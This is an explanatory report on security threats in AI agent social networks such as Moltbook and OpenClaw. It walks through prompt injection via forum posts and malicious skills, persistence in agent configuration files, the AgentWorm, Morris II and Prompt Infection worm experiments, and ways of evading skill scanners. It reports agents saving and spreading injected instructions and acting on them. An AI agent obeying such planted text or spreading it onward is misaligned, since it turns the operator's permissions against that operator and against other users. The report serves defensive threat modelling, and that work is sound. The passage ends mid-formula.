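# Threat modelling for agent social networks

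## What is an agent social network, and what is a threat model?

An agent social network is a shared system in which AI agents belonging to many people and organisations exchange messages and build reputations with one another. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act for a person or organisation, called its operator, by doing things like answering emails, editing files or making purchases. A bad post on an ordinary social network may misinform a person who reads it, but an agent may act on such a post immediately, using its operator's accounts, even while the operator is asleep.

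Such networks came to wide notice in early 2026 with Moltbook, a public forum for agents. According to *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the security firm Irregular, it reportedly attracted millions of agents within days. Moltbook's makers built it for OpenClaw, free and open-source agent software that was first released in November 2025 and runs mostly on users' own machines. In other networks, agents from different companies find and hire one another through shared protocols, or agents inside one firm hand each other work. In all of these networks, agents take in text from other agents and act on it.

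A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, what could go wrong, and what its owners will do about it. Writing one for an agent network requires some knowledge of what an agent contains and how a message travels through it.

### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text. At each step it receives a single sequence of text, called the context, which contains the operator's request, any standing instructions, the earlier conversation and any page or message the agent has just fetched. Tools turn some of the model's output into actions, such as running a command or calling an online service. Memory carries text from one session to the next. Permissions are the accounts, files and spending powers the operator has given the agent.

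Real software divides the work among more components. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) lists seven in OpenClaw: the user interface, a gateway that routes messages between chat apps and the rest of the system, a runtime that plans tasks and calls tools, the model (which the operator can swap), a skill system, a memory system, and "execution nodes" such as the file system, the terminal and the browser. The paper also divides memory into working memory for intermediate results, a short-term record of recent conversations, and a long-term store of preferences and accumulated knowledge. The long-term store matters most for security, because a sentence that gets into it can re-enter the context long after the conversation that produced it.

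Permissions are easy to overlook because diagrams don't show them as separate boxes. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent with a single trusted operator by default runs commands on the host computer without asking for approval. The maintainers say this is intentional, and also warn that everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares the tool authority its operator has delegated to it.

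### One message, from post to action

Suppose a stranger's agent publishes a post on a public forum. The forum's server stores the text, and at first nothing else happens.

An agent encounters the post through its heartbeat, a timer that makes it fetch and process new content without being asked. In OpenClaw the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some login methods, and each time the model runs a full turn with its tools available. Under the default prompt, the model is meant to read a checklist file named HEARTBEAT.md, if one exists, and follow it strictly. Irregular describe joining Moltbook as adding a line to this checklist with instructions to fetch the latest posts and engage with them. Intervals typically run from 30 minutes to four hours, so the agent collects strangers' text between six and 48 times a day.

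The fetched post now enters the model's context. By default, OpenClaw runs heartbeats in the agent's main session, so the stranger's post sits in the same context as the operator's conversation history. The operator can turn on a setting that gives each heartbeat a fresh session. The model's next output may be a harmless reply or a tool call, which the runtime executes with the operator's permissions. The operator may see none of this, because the default delivery target for heartbeat messages is "none".

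An agent's turn can have two lasting effects. The agent may post a reply, which other agents will fetch on their own heartbeats. It may also write to its own files, including the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, which is an ordinary file in its workspace. If the model mistakes a malicious post for an instruction and copies it into the checklist, a one-off message becomes a standing task, which the agent treats as the operator's wish on every later heartbeat. Irregular single this out as a severe failure. OpenClaw's maintainers write that the agent can update the file "if you ask it to", but that condition depends on the model's ability to tell who is asking.

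Restricting who can message an agent does not block this route. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and leave the message unprocessed. This stops direct messages from strangers but not strangers' posts that the agent fetches itself. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* therefore counts the content an agent reads as a threat, regardless of who is allowed to message it.

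### Skills

A skill is a shareable package of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability. In OpenClaw, it is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, and optional supporting files. Wang and colleagues describe three layers: metadata that helps the agent decide when the skill applies, natural-language instructions that guide the model through the task, and resources such as scripts and templates. Operators can install skills from ClawHub, a public registry where developers publish them.

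OpenClaw's *Skills* advises treating third-party skills as untrusted code and reading them before enabling them. A skill deserves more suspicion than a post because it stays in place until someone removes it, and the agent consults it as guidance on how to work. By default, a ClawHub skill goes into the workspace folder, which has the highest priority of the places OpenClaw looks for skills. OpenClaw therefore uses a community skill instead of a built-in one with the same name, though it reports the clash as a warning.

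ClawHub scans what developers publish. OpenClaw's *Skill format* describes one check, which compares what a skill declares it needs with what its code uses and flags mismatches, such as a credential that the code reads but the declaration omits. This catches concealment, but it cannot show that the operator would want a behaviour the skill openly declares. Wang and colleagues cite a count by Cisco in which 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills contained at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability may result from carelessness, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious.

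### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022, and many security engineers first took the problem for a new version of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a website form and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

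Language models have no equivalent. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model does not have separate categories for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from the sequence of text it is given. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it. Because the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's line are in the same sequence, the model may follow either.

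Developers can make prompt injection harder by training models to prioritise instructions from the proper source, running detectors, and labelling outside text. For example, OpenClaw wraps external content in boundary markers and removes strings that some models would mistake for a change of speaker. But the markers are also just text in the model's input. David C thinks such measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

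He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a security term for a program that is misled into using its own authority for a party that lacks it. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer's job is to limit what the model can do when confused. One rule he recommends is to lower a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading a public forum would then hold only the few powers its operator would give an anonymous stranger.

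The maintainers of OpenClaw cite a 2026 crowdsourced contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also cite published success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences once attackers adapt to them. These results are compatible because the contest averaged over a crowd's attempts and counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The higher figure describes attackers who keep working on one defence until they get through. Newer models have since replaced both models in the contest, but operators choosing defences still need to consider which kind of attacker to expect.

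The damage a successful injection can do is limited by what the agent is able to do. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". Irregular broadens this to authority, exposure and action, to cover harms other than stolen data, such as deleted files or unauthorised spending. An agent on a social network has exposure by design, and it can take at least some actions, because it posts. Of the three, authority is the easiest for its operator to cut.

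### Three kinds of network

On a public forum such as Moltbook, agents post to an audience, and almost any operator's agent can join. In a protocol-based network, agents look for one another to get work done. The main example is A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard for messages between agents. Each agent has an Agent Card, a document that states its identity, address and abilities. An agent picks another from a registry of available agents and sends it a task. A related standard, MCP (the Model Context Protocol), connects agents to tools and data. A closed network consists of agents inside one organisation, which controls which agents can join.

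| Risk | Public forum | Protocol-based network | Closed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in another agent's message | Yes | Yes | Yes, once outside text gets in |
| Malicious or faulty skills and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One party behind many identities | Yes, if joining is cheap | Yes, unless the registry checks identity | Little, if the organisation issues identities |
| Faked standing | Yes, through votes | Yes, through ratings and job history | Little |
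| A task that changes as agents pass it on | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Errors that spread through dependence | Some | Yes | Yes |

Hidden instructions threaten all three because, wherever agents communicate, one agent's output becomes another's input. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) describes a further danger specific to delegation. If an attacker alters a task's description or limits at one step, each later agent carries out the wrong task as instructed, using services it is authorised to use.

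Closed networks are probably the safest against strangers with fake accounts, but agents inside them often trust each other more. On a single OpenClaw gateway, any tool-enabled agent that runs outside a sandbox can by default read and message the sessions of every other agent. OpenClaw's maintainers do not consider this a flaw, because they design each gateway for one operator or one mutually trusting team. They tell people who distrust one another to run separate gateways. This default becomes a problem when one of the agents reads email from outside. A common precaution is to have a "reader" agent with no powerful tools summarise the email for a more capable agent. This helps, but Deng and colleagues point out that a malicious page can also affect agents that read summaries of it, so OpenClaw's maintainers advise operators to restrict which agents may pass text to the main agent.

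### Threat modelling and its vocabulary

Threat modelling usually proceeds by four questions. What are we building? What can go wrong? What will we do about it? Did it work?

Suppose an operator's agent handles her email and reads a public forum every half hour. She answers "what are we building?" by drawing the parts of the system and the data that moves between them. She marks her assets, the things worth protecting, on the drawing: her correspondence, her passwords, her money, her reputation, and the standing her agent has earned on the forum. She also marks each trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties that do not fully trust each other. Deng and colleagues count every interface where an agent receives or sends information as a trust boundary, so her drawing has boundaries at the forum, the inbox, the skill registry, the memory store, and every tool.

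Answering "What can go wrong?" requires defining an adversary, meaning a party with stated aims and abilities. Her adversary can publish posts and open new accounts but cannot touch her computer. The attack surface is the set of points where the adversary can put something in or get something out. Checklists help at this stage, such as STRIDE, which lists six types of threat, and MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers. An example of the result is an entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO analysis of OpenClaw. It describes an attacker who gradually shifts a long conversation until the model drops its safeguards. The entry rates this threat "High", identifies the part of the code concerned, and lists a mitigation, which is that OpenClaw periodically summarises the session and discards older context.

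The operator can answer the third question by blocking the threat, but she can also take away a permission, add an approval step, leave the forum, or knowingly accept the risk. She answers the fourth by testing, for example by posting a harmless instruction of her own and checking whether the agent obeys it.

What counts as a threat depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. OpenClaw's maintainers close vulnerability reports without action if they describe only prompt injection and no bypass of a policy, login or sandbox. The maintainers assume that someone will manipulate the language model, and they hold whoever sets the permissions responsible for dealing with it. For the operator whose agent reads a forum, prompt injection is the main concern. Both positions are coherent, but if an operator relies on the maintainers' threat model instead of her own, nobody deals with prompt injection.

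### What a network adds

Most of the problems described so far could also arise when a single agent reads a hostile web page. The clearest change in a network is that an attack can spread from one agent to another. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious post compromises 0.5% of the agents that read it. If 10,000 agents read it, 50 are compromised. If each of those reposts the text to 200 new readers, it compromises one more agent on average. That average is the reproduction number, R, and when R is above 1, the number of new victims grows with every round. This calculation treats readers as independent, but many run the same model, so a text that works on one may well work on a large share of the others.

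Reputation gives an attacker reach that a web page lacks. If agents use votes and ratings to choose what to read or whom to hire, a party that earns or fakes a good record can place its text in front of more readers, who have more reason to trust it. Records are easy to fake where accounts are easy to create. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that appear independent, so twenty agents that agree may all belong to one person. Even a careful operator's agent gains nothing from checking a claim with several peers if the same party wrote all the replies.

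Irregular note that agents' individually safe actions can also add up to a harmful outcome, even when every installed tool is benign and correctly signed. They compare Moltbook at scale to an opt-in botnet, a population of privileged machines whose owners have voluntarily connected them to one shared channel. Anyone who controls the channel, including someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, could send one instruction to all the machines at once. A threat model limited to a single agent can cover all of that agent's permissions and inputs and still leave out this risk, because the asset at risk is the whole population, which no single operator owns.

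## What did Moltbook show about security in an open agent network?

Most of what researchers know about attacks in an open agent network comes from the first few weeks of Moltbook. Matt Schlicht launched the forum on 28 January 2026 and said he wrote none of its code. An AI assistant wrote it from his descriptions, a practice called vibe coding. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* reports that Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs.

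### How agents join, post and vote

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote them up or down, and each account has a reputation score called karma. To sign up an agent, a person tells it to read an instruction file on the site. The agent registers and receives an access key and a link. The person uses the link to claim the account, confirming an email address and publishing a code on X. The agent then posts through Moltbook's API, an interface that lets programs send commands to the site.

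Moltbook may require a "reverse CAPTCHA", a test meant to prove that the poster is a machine, before a post appears. A person can write a program that uses a language model to pass the test, so passing doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the post.

Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* explains that an agent that has joined Moltbook fetches an instruction file from the site's server at each heartbeat. The file suggests checking private messages every time and the feed every few hours. An agent set up this way takes standing instructions from whoever runs the forum, in addition to reading what strangers post there.

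Moltbook was still running in October 2026. For *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame collected 24,538 posts from January to October and compared the early weeks with June to September. Posts about consciousness had become rarer, while posts about security and permissions had risen from 6.8% to 13.8% of the sample. Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October, of which 214,000 (7.3%) were verified and linked to a person.

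The ten busiest accounts wrote 52% of recent posts, up from 6% in the viral phase. Three accounts posted about every three minutes, although the public limit is one post per half hour, and Exame could not establish whether they had an exemption. This concentration matters more for security than the millions of registrations, because anyone who took over those ten accounts would write about half of the new posts that other agents fetch.

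### The exposed database

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. A website built on Supabase normally includes a key in the code it sends to every visitor's browser. This is safe if the site's owner has set row-level security rules that limit which rows of each table each visitor can read or change. With those rules in place, the key only identifies the project, as Gal Nagli of the cloud security firm Wiz explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who found the public key could read and change the whole production database without logging in.

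Nagli's team found the key within minutes of browsing the site, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. They contacted Schlicht on the evening of 31 January. Closing the hole took four rounds of fixes over about three hours, because the researchers kept discovering tables and permissions that the previous round had missed. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same misconfiguration independently. Wiz reported these exposures:

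| Exposed data | Number | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | About 1.5 million | Keys for posting as any registered agent |
| Owner records | Just over 17,000 | Personal details of the people behind the agents |
| Sign-up addresses | 29,631 | Emails of people awaiting a product for developers |
| Private conversations | 4,060 | Unencrypted messages between agents |
| All records | About 4.75 million | Everything in the tables the researchers mapped |

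Wiz's total of more than 35,000 email addresses is the best figure to use because its researchers saw the data. Fortune (2026) reported the same figure, but SecurityBrief UK reported about 30,000 and Neowin over 20,000. SecurityBrief UK's figure is close to the number of records in the sign-up table alone, which the researchers found only near the end of their work. Adding the owner records gives about 47,000, well above Wiz's total, so some owners probably had no stored address or appeared in both tables. Neowin's figure matches neither table.

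Each of the 1.5 million tokens gave access to a Moltbook account, but none by itself gave access to an operator's computer or email. Many of the accounts were also empty. Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов* reports Nagli's statement that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, when the site claimed 1.4 million. Wiz divided 1.5 million agents by 17,000 owners to get 88 agents per person. If Nagli's test accounts were still in the database, the ratio without them would be about 59. A few people running huge fleets could produce either average.

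Some of the private messages between agents contained working credentials for services outside Moltbook, including OpenAI keys in plain text. The agents that sent them apparently assumed that only the recipient could read the messages. Moltbook reset its own keys, according to TechRadar, but only the affected operators could cancel keys issued by other companies.

### Why write access was worse

After the first fix blocked reading of the sensitive tables, Nagli's team could still change posts on the live site, and they edited one as a test. Wiz ranked this as more serious than the data leak. Strange text on a defaced website usually just puzzles or annoys a person, but an agent may act on it.

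An attacker with write access would also not have needed to build an audience. A post from an ordinary account has to attract votes before many agents see it, but someone who can edit the database can replace the text of an already popular post by a high-karma account. Zenity Labs later found posts that had stayed in Moltbook's "Hot" list for more than 17 days while agents fetched them repeatedly. One edit to such a post could have reached agents for weeks, and they would have had no sign that the author hadn't written it.

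Wiz did not report that anyone had used the hole this way, but it pointed out that the exposure put the integrity of every post, vote and karma score from those days in doubt. This also affects research, because both large studies of Moltbook's content include posts from before the fix.

### A harmless link and a thousand visits

The Wiz disclosure established what content an attacker could have shown to agents, but not whether agents would respond to it. Zenity Labs, the research arm of an agent security company, tested this without breaking into anything. It published posts that encouraged agents to follow a link to a page the researchers controlled. The page only logged each connection.

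The hard part of reaching agents on Moltbook was getting a post seen. An agent's feed call returned the 15 newest posts by default, and cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds. The spam accidentally protected agents from other posts, including attacks, by pushing them out of view. Zenity's researchers say in one place that an ordinary post stayed in view for less than a minute and in another that it lasted five to ten minutes. If agents check the feed at random moments once every half hour, a post visible for one minute reaches about 3% of them, and one visible for ten minutes reaches about a third. Either post would reach a smaller share of agents that check only every few hours.

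Moltbook also had some deliberate defences. A new account could post once every two hours, and once every 30 minutes after its first day. Moltbook suspended accounts for 24 hours for repeating a post, and for a week if they did it again. The researchers got around the limits by running several accounts and varying the text, and they used their own accounts to upvote their posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity. Like any per-account limit where accounts are easy to create, these rules restrain an honest operator with one agent much more than an attacker with twenty.

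The team first tested its posts in a laboratory copy of the feed, on agents running GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus models. The agents mostly ignored crude prompt injections and posts that looked like spam. Posts that read like interesting contributions to the forum did much better, which makes the campaign hard to filter.

In less than a week, the page logged over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses, which identify internet connections. The addresses were spread across over 70 countries, with 468 in the United States. Zenity Labs treats each visit as an agent that read a post and decided to follow the link, but the logs show only that a device at each address requested the page after the link appeared. Some visitors may have been people, or programs that automatically open every link they find. The number of addresses also doesn't give the number of agents, since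 an agent can use several addresses or share one with other agents. Zenity's write-up reports over 1,000 "unique agents" in its results but hundreds in its conclusion.

Even if every visitor was an agent, opening a link is normal for an agent while browsing, and many operators would have allowed it. The same agents might have refused to reveal a password or run a command. The campaign's success rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. A modeller would need that rate to estimate how far an attack could spread. The campaign does show that, within days, a stranger with no special access could use ordinary posts to make a large number of machines around the world send a request of the stranger's choosing. This would be the first step in a harmful version of the campaign.

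### What the posts contained

Two large studies examined what agents on Moltbook were exposed to. The larger, *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), covers 228,684 posts published by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February. A language model first separated benign posts from the rest, then assigned each remaining post to one of three categories. Toxic posts were openly hostile. Manipulative posts used pressure, false authority or urgency. Malicious posts contained harmful material such as scams, attempts to steal credentials and harmful commands.

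The model marked 18.28% of posts as harmful in some way, but not all of these posts attacked agents. Manipulative posts made up 12.88% of the sample, toxic posts 3.7%, and malicious posts only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts. The researchers checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often over the manipulative category, which they warn may include too much. A cybersecurity specialist also reviewed the posts flagged as malicious, so the figure for that category is the most reliable. However, the malicious category also includes posts that don't attack agents. Its second-largest cluster consisted of predictions that civilisation would collapse, all from two accounts.

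Some of the posts that targeted agents imitated system messages to make them vote or follow accounts. Others asked agents to install new skills, reveal their keys, run commands on the host computer, or send their model traffic through an outside server whose owner could read every prompt. 10a Labs found such posts in the same communities as ordinary discussion of tools and automation, so an operator could not avoid them by keeping an agent out of a few bad submolts.

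Much of the harmful material came from very few accounts. On 31 January, two accounts, probably run by one operator, published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the classifier marked all of them as harmful, that operator wrote about a sixth of all the harmful posts in the study. Moltbook introduced its CAPTCHA only afterwards.

The second study, *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), covers 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days ending on 5 February. It classified them using lists of keywords and text patterns instead of a language model. A broad list marked 28.7% of the posts as related to safety, but this included any talk of consciousness or ethics. A narrower detector found 15,915 attack instances, which the paper puts at about 4% of all content. Social engineering (attempts to persuade or deceive the reader) made up 31.9% of the instances,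 and prompt injection only 3.7%. Most of the rest was what the paper calls API injection.

The study's best-known result is that attack posts received six times the engagement of normal posts. This figure compares mean scores, which were 309.3 for attack posts and 51.3 for normal posts. Attack posts also received 2.1 times as many comments, with an average of 8.0 against 3.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform's ranking rewards attacks.

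The sixfold figure is weak evidence for that. The four highest-scoring posts on the site, all labelled social engineering in the paper, had between 586,000 and 731,000 points each. Other averages in the paper imply that all the posts together had about 8.5 million points, so these four held about a third of them. A mean that includes even one such post is a poor measure of a typical attack. Somebody may also have manufactured the votes. Three of the four posts came from accounts that were among the four most active on the site, each with more than 19,000 comments in nine days, and the paper describes another post that revealed a flaw in the voting system and included working code to exploit it. The ratio for comments is probably the better guide, although automated accounts wrote many of the comments.

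Faked votes can still do damage, because agents that browse by popularity will see whatever the votes have pushed up. But if the votes were faked, high scores for hostile content show how easily someone could rig the ranking, not that agents prefer such content. Sybil attacks make it harder to answer the larger question of whether agents can rely on reputation at all.

Zhang and colleagues also classified the replies to attack posts. In 17.0% of them, the agent discussed the post as an interesting philosophical position. Another 7.5% were warnings or reports. In 4.9%, the agent agreed to comply, but the researchers could not check whether it went on to do so. They also scanned for leaked secrets and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 accounts, but a match shows only that a string has the right format.

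People still cite an older count of 506 posts containing prompt injection, from a risk assessment by Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Simula research laboratory in Norway. They gathered roughly 20,000 posts in the site's first days and found injections in 2.6% of them. Zhang and colleagues, who used the archive that Riegler and Gautam built, ran an attack detector on a sample almost seven times as large and found only about 590 prompt injections. A separate scan in the same paper matched 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including stock injection phrases. 10a Labs counted 1,884 posts with an injection in one campaign on a single day. Such large differences must come mainly from how each team defined and detected an injection. All the counts show that attempts were common from the first week, but none of them can be used as the probability that a given post is an attack.

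### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In early February 2026 the security firm Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 (about 12%) malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign. The skills were disguised as useful tools, and their instructions directed the user to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually password-stealing software.

Unlike Cisco's count of skills with vulnerabilities, this one covers deliberately malicious skills, but it still counts listings. One campaign can upload hundreds of near-identical skills that few people install, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how many of the skills operators were running were malicious.

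Attackers could also use the forum and the registry together. One post in the 10a Labs sample offered a three-minute guide to becoming a "citizen" of an agent government. The first step was to install a package that the researchers describe as complex malware, which enrolled the machine in a botnet and stole its API keys. If an agent followed such a guide, its machine would stay compromised after the agent had moved on from the post. Some agents, or their operators, were aware of the danger. Code trust and malicious skills were the third most common topic among posts with more than 50 comments.

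### Scripts, puppets and people

Sceptics doubt that Moltbook was really a network of agents. In the Wiz post, Nagli wrote that it was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The site then had no way to tell an agent from a person with a script. According to TechRadar's summary, CNBC reported that people appeared to direct each post explicitly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy soon called the site "a dumpster fire", though his early enthusiasm had helped to make it famous.

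The data give the sceptics a good deal of support. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or duplicate posts, in 13.7% of accounts. Just over half of all comments were exact copies of other comments. Activity followed the working day in North America and Europe, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that people were running most agents interactively. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, a preprint that Exame describes, Ning Li of Tsinghua University looked for viral episodes that had begun with a clearly autonomous agent and found none. Exame itself found 651 comments in which the agent had apparently published its own instructions or drafts.

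10a Labs answers that a harmful post is equally harmful whether an agent or a person wrote it. That is true, but the risk depends on who reads the post. A script that publishes spam on a timer never reads the forum, so a malicious post there cannot affect it. An agent whose operator approves every action is exposed, but much less so than one that runs unattended. The sceptical evidence therefore lowers the estimated number of potential victims, perhaps from millions to thousands, without changing the number of potential attackers. Zenity's thousand addresses are the closest thing to a direct count of readers, and they are a lower bound because most agents probably never saw the posts.

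The sceptics' other objection is that studies of posts measure text but seldom what agents did after reading it. Those actions take place on operators' machines, where researchers collecting public posts cannot see them. 10a Labs states that it did not try to measure compromise. Zenity Labs did observe a harmless action, and also noticed other accounts republishing variations of its posts. Researchers have mostly had to study in the laboratory whether a harmful instruction can keep spreading this way from agent to agent without its author's help.

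## How does a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent?

A malicious instruction spreads when an agent that has read it passes it on to other agents. Security researchers call text that does this a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. The text has to get through four stages at each agent, usually in this order, and different controls work at each stage.

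| Stage | What happens | Controls that interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The text enters an agent's context | Removing posts, limiting how many agents one message can reach, separating networks |
| Acceptance | The model treats the text as an instruction | Model training, detectors, labels on outside text |
| Persistence | The agent saves the text in its memory or configuration | Write-protected configuration, checks on what enters memory, sandboxes that discard changes |
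| Onward transmission | The agent posts or sends the text where others will read it | Approval before posting, posting limits, a list of permitted outside addresses |

The table omits the harmful action itself, such as stealing a password, because an agent that refuses every harmful command may still repeat the text to others. Persistence isn't strictly necessary either, since an agent can repeat a message in the same session it reads it, but saved text gives the agent many more chances to do so. A control that halves the chance of passing any one stage roughly halves the number of new victims at each step.

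### Two demonstrations from 2024

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm. It targeted email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they store incoming messages and search them for relevant material when drafting a reply. The assistant stored a malicious email before any model had acted on it. When the assistant later retrieved that email for a draft, the model could follow its instructions and add private details and a copy of the malicious text to the outgoing message. The recipient's assistant then stored that message too.

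*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a test of the Morris II worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, a compromised assistant infected a new assistant with about one in five of the emails it generated. At that rate, five emails to new assistants are enough, on average, for the worm to replace itself.

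*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that talk to one another directly. In a simulated town of 50 agents running GPT-4o, random pairs held a conversation each turn, and one agent started out compromised. The malicious text reached all 50 in about 11 turns. The number of victims grew almost exponentially at first, then more slowly as clean agents ran out. But the simulation let the injected text override the agents' original instructions, so the result is little evidence of how often an agent would accept such text from a stranger.

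The study is more informative about persistence. Each agent brought three memories into a conversation, selected partly by an importance score that the model assigned. The model gave the malicious text an average score of 1.94 out of 10, and the outbreak ended within a few turns because other memories were selected instead. When the researchers changed the text so that the model scored it 10, it spread to every agent, even though the agents' contacts were the same in both tests.

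### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, moved from simulated towns to software that people use. They ran several unmodified OpenClaw agents on one isolated machine. Each agent had its own files and was connected to the others only by a relay that imitated a group chat. The researchers compromised the first agent themselves, then let it talk to a clean agent without human intervention, for up to three attempts of up to eight turns each.

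The worm targeted AGENTS.md, a file of standing rules that OpenClaw loads into the context at the start of every session. Text in this file carries the operator's authority. The compromised agent could reach another agent's file by three routes. On the web route, it shared a link to a page containing the attacker's text. On the skill route, it recommended a malicious skill whose setup instructions altered the file. On the direct route, it sent the text in the chat and asked the other agent to adopt it.

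The team combined each route with three harmful actions: collecting information about the host computer, wasting its resources, and fetching further commands from the attacker. They tested each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a complete success only if the target saved the text, carried out the action after a restart, and repeated the text in a later routine conversation. The worm succeeded completely in 63% of trials.

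| Model | Saved the text | Carried out the action | Repeated the text | Complete success | By web | By skill | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 66% | 91% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 73% | 89% | 71% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 39% | 90% | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 42% | 87% | 39% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 37% | 53% | 31% |
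| Average | 77% | 69% | 73% | 63% | 51% | 82% | 55% |

The main barrier was getting the text into the file, where about 23% of trials failed. Agents that had saved the text nearly always repeated it. Kimi-K2.5 was a partial exception. It often refused to run the harmful command after the restart, but it repeated the text in more trials than it ran the command. Zhang, Wei and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers.

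GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super resisted most attempts by link or chat message, but attempts through skills succeeded about nine times in ten. The skill figures may overstate the attacker's success, because the researchers list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment. The trials probably left out the decision to install the skill, when a cautious operator could refuse.

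The worm succeeded on the first attempt in an average of 46% of trials, and two further attempts raised this to 63%. For Kimi-K2.5, the rate rose from 22% to 40%. Once the text was in the configuration file, it survived five restarts in all 90 further trials, and no agent removed it.

The team also let the worm spread from agent to agent for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through the web and 3.0 through direct messages. The default model, MiniMax-M2.5, was the most compliant of the five tested, so chains through other models would probably be shorter. None of the five came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and some have since had newer versions. Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect a worm to spread more slowly on real channels, where other messages compete for an agent's attention and people may notice a strange request.

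#### The transfer test

To test whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw, the team attacked Hermes Agent, separate software from Nous Research. Hermes scans a skill for more than 65 patterns before installing it, and loads the skill's full instructions only when they are relevant to a conversation. The scanner blocked the original malicious skills every time, but after the researchers rewrote them, every version passed with no warnings.

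In 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5 on Hermes, the adapted skills succeeded completely 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the same route and model on OpenClaw. The share of agents that saved the text fell from 97% to 77%, and the share that carried out the action fell from 94% to 67%. Hermes's design slowed the worm but could not stop an attacker who could test skills against the scanner beforehand. The team could not test the web route because Hermes refuses links to private network addresses, whereas a real attacker's page would have a public address.

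#### The defences

The team tried three sets of written security rules, modelled on those that OpenClaw users share, on four of the five models. Without rules, the worm succeeded completely in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful lowered this to 55%, a rule to treat outside content as data to 53%, and an explicit ban on changing configuration at a stranger's request to 37%. When the rules failed, the agent had usually read the rule and the malicious text in the same file and given them equal weight.

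Restricting the shell commands that an agent could run prevented any complete successes, but only because a complete success required the harmful action. Agents still saved the text in 75% of trials and repeated it in 70%, almost as often as before, because OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool that the restriction didn't cover.

Running all tools in a sandbox, a temporary container cut off from the host's files, brought every stage to zero. The agent's edits to AGENTS.md stayed in the container and disappeared with it. This result follows from how the sandbox works, so it should hold for other models. An agent can still read a message and repeat it within the same session, and the sandbox also discards edits that the operator might have wanted.

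Few operators seem to use these controls. Among 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, none turned on the sandbox and three restricted commands, while 51 required a login from anyone contacting the agent. Only 14 of the files collected came from active deployments, so the sample is weak evidence about OpenClaw users in general. A login requirement would not have stopped AgentWorm, because the malicious text reaches an agent that has already logged in to the chat.

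### From one victim to an outbreak

Whether a worm dies out or takes off depends on the reproduction number, R:

R = readers reached before removal × chance that a reader accepts the text and passes it on

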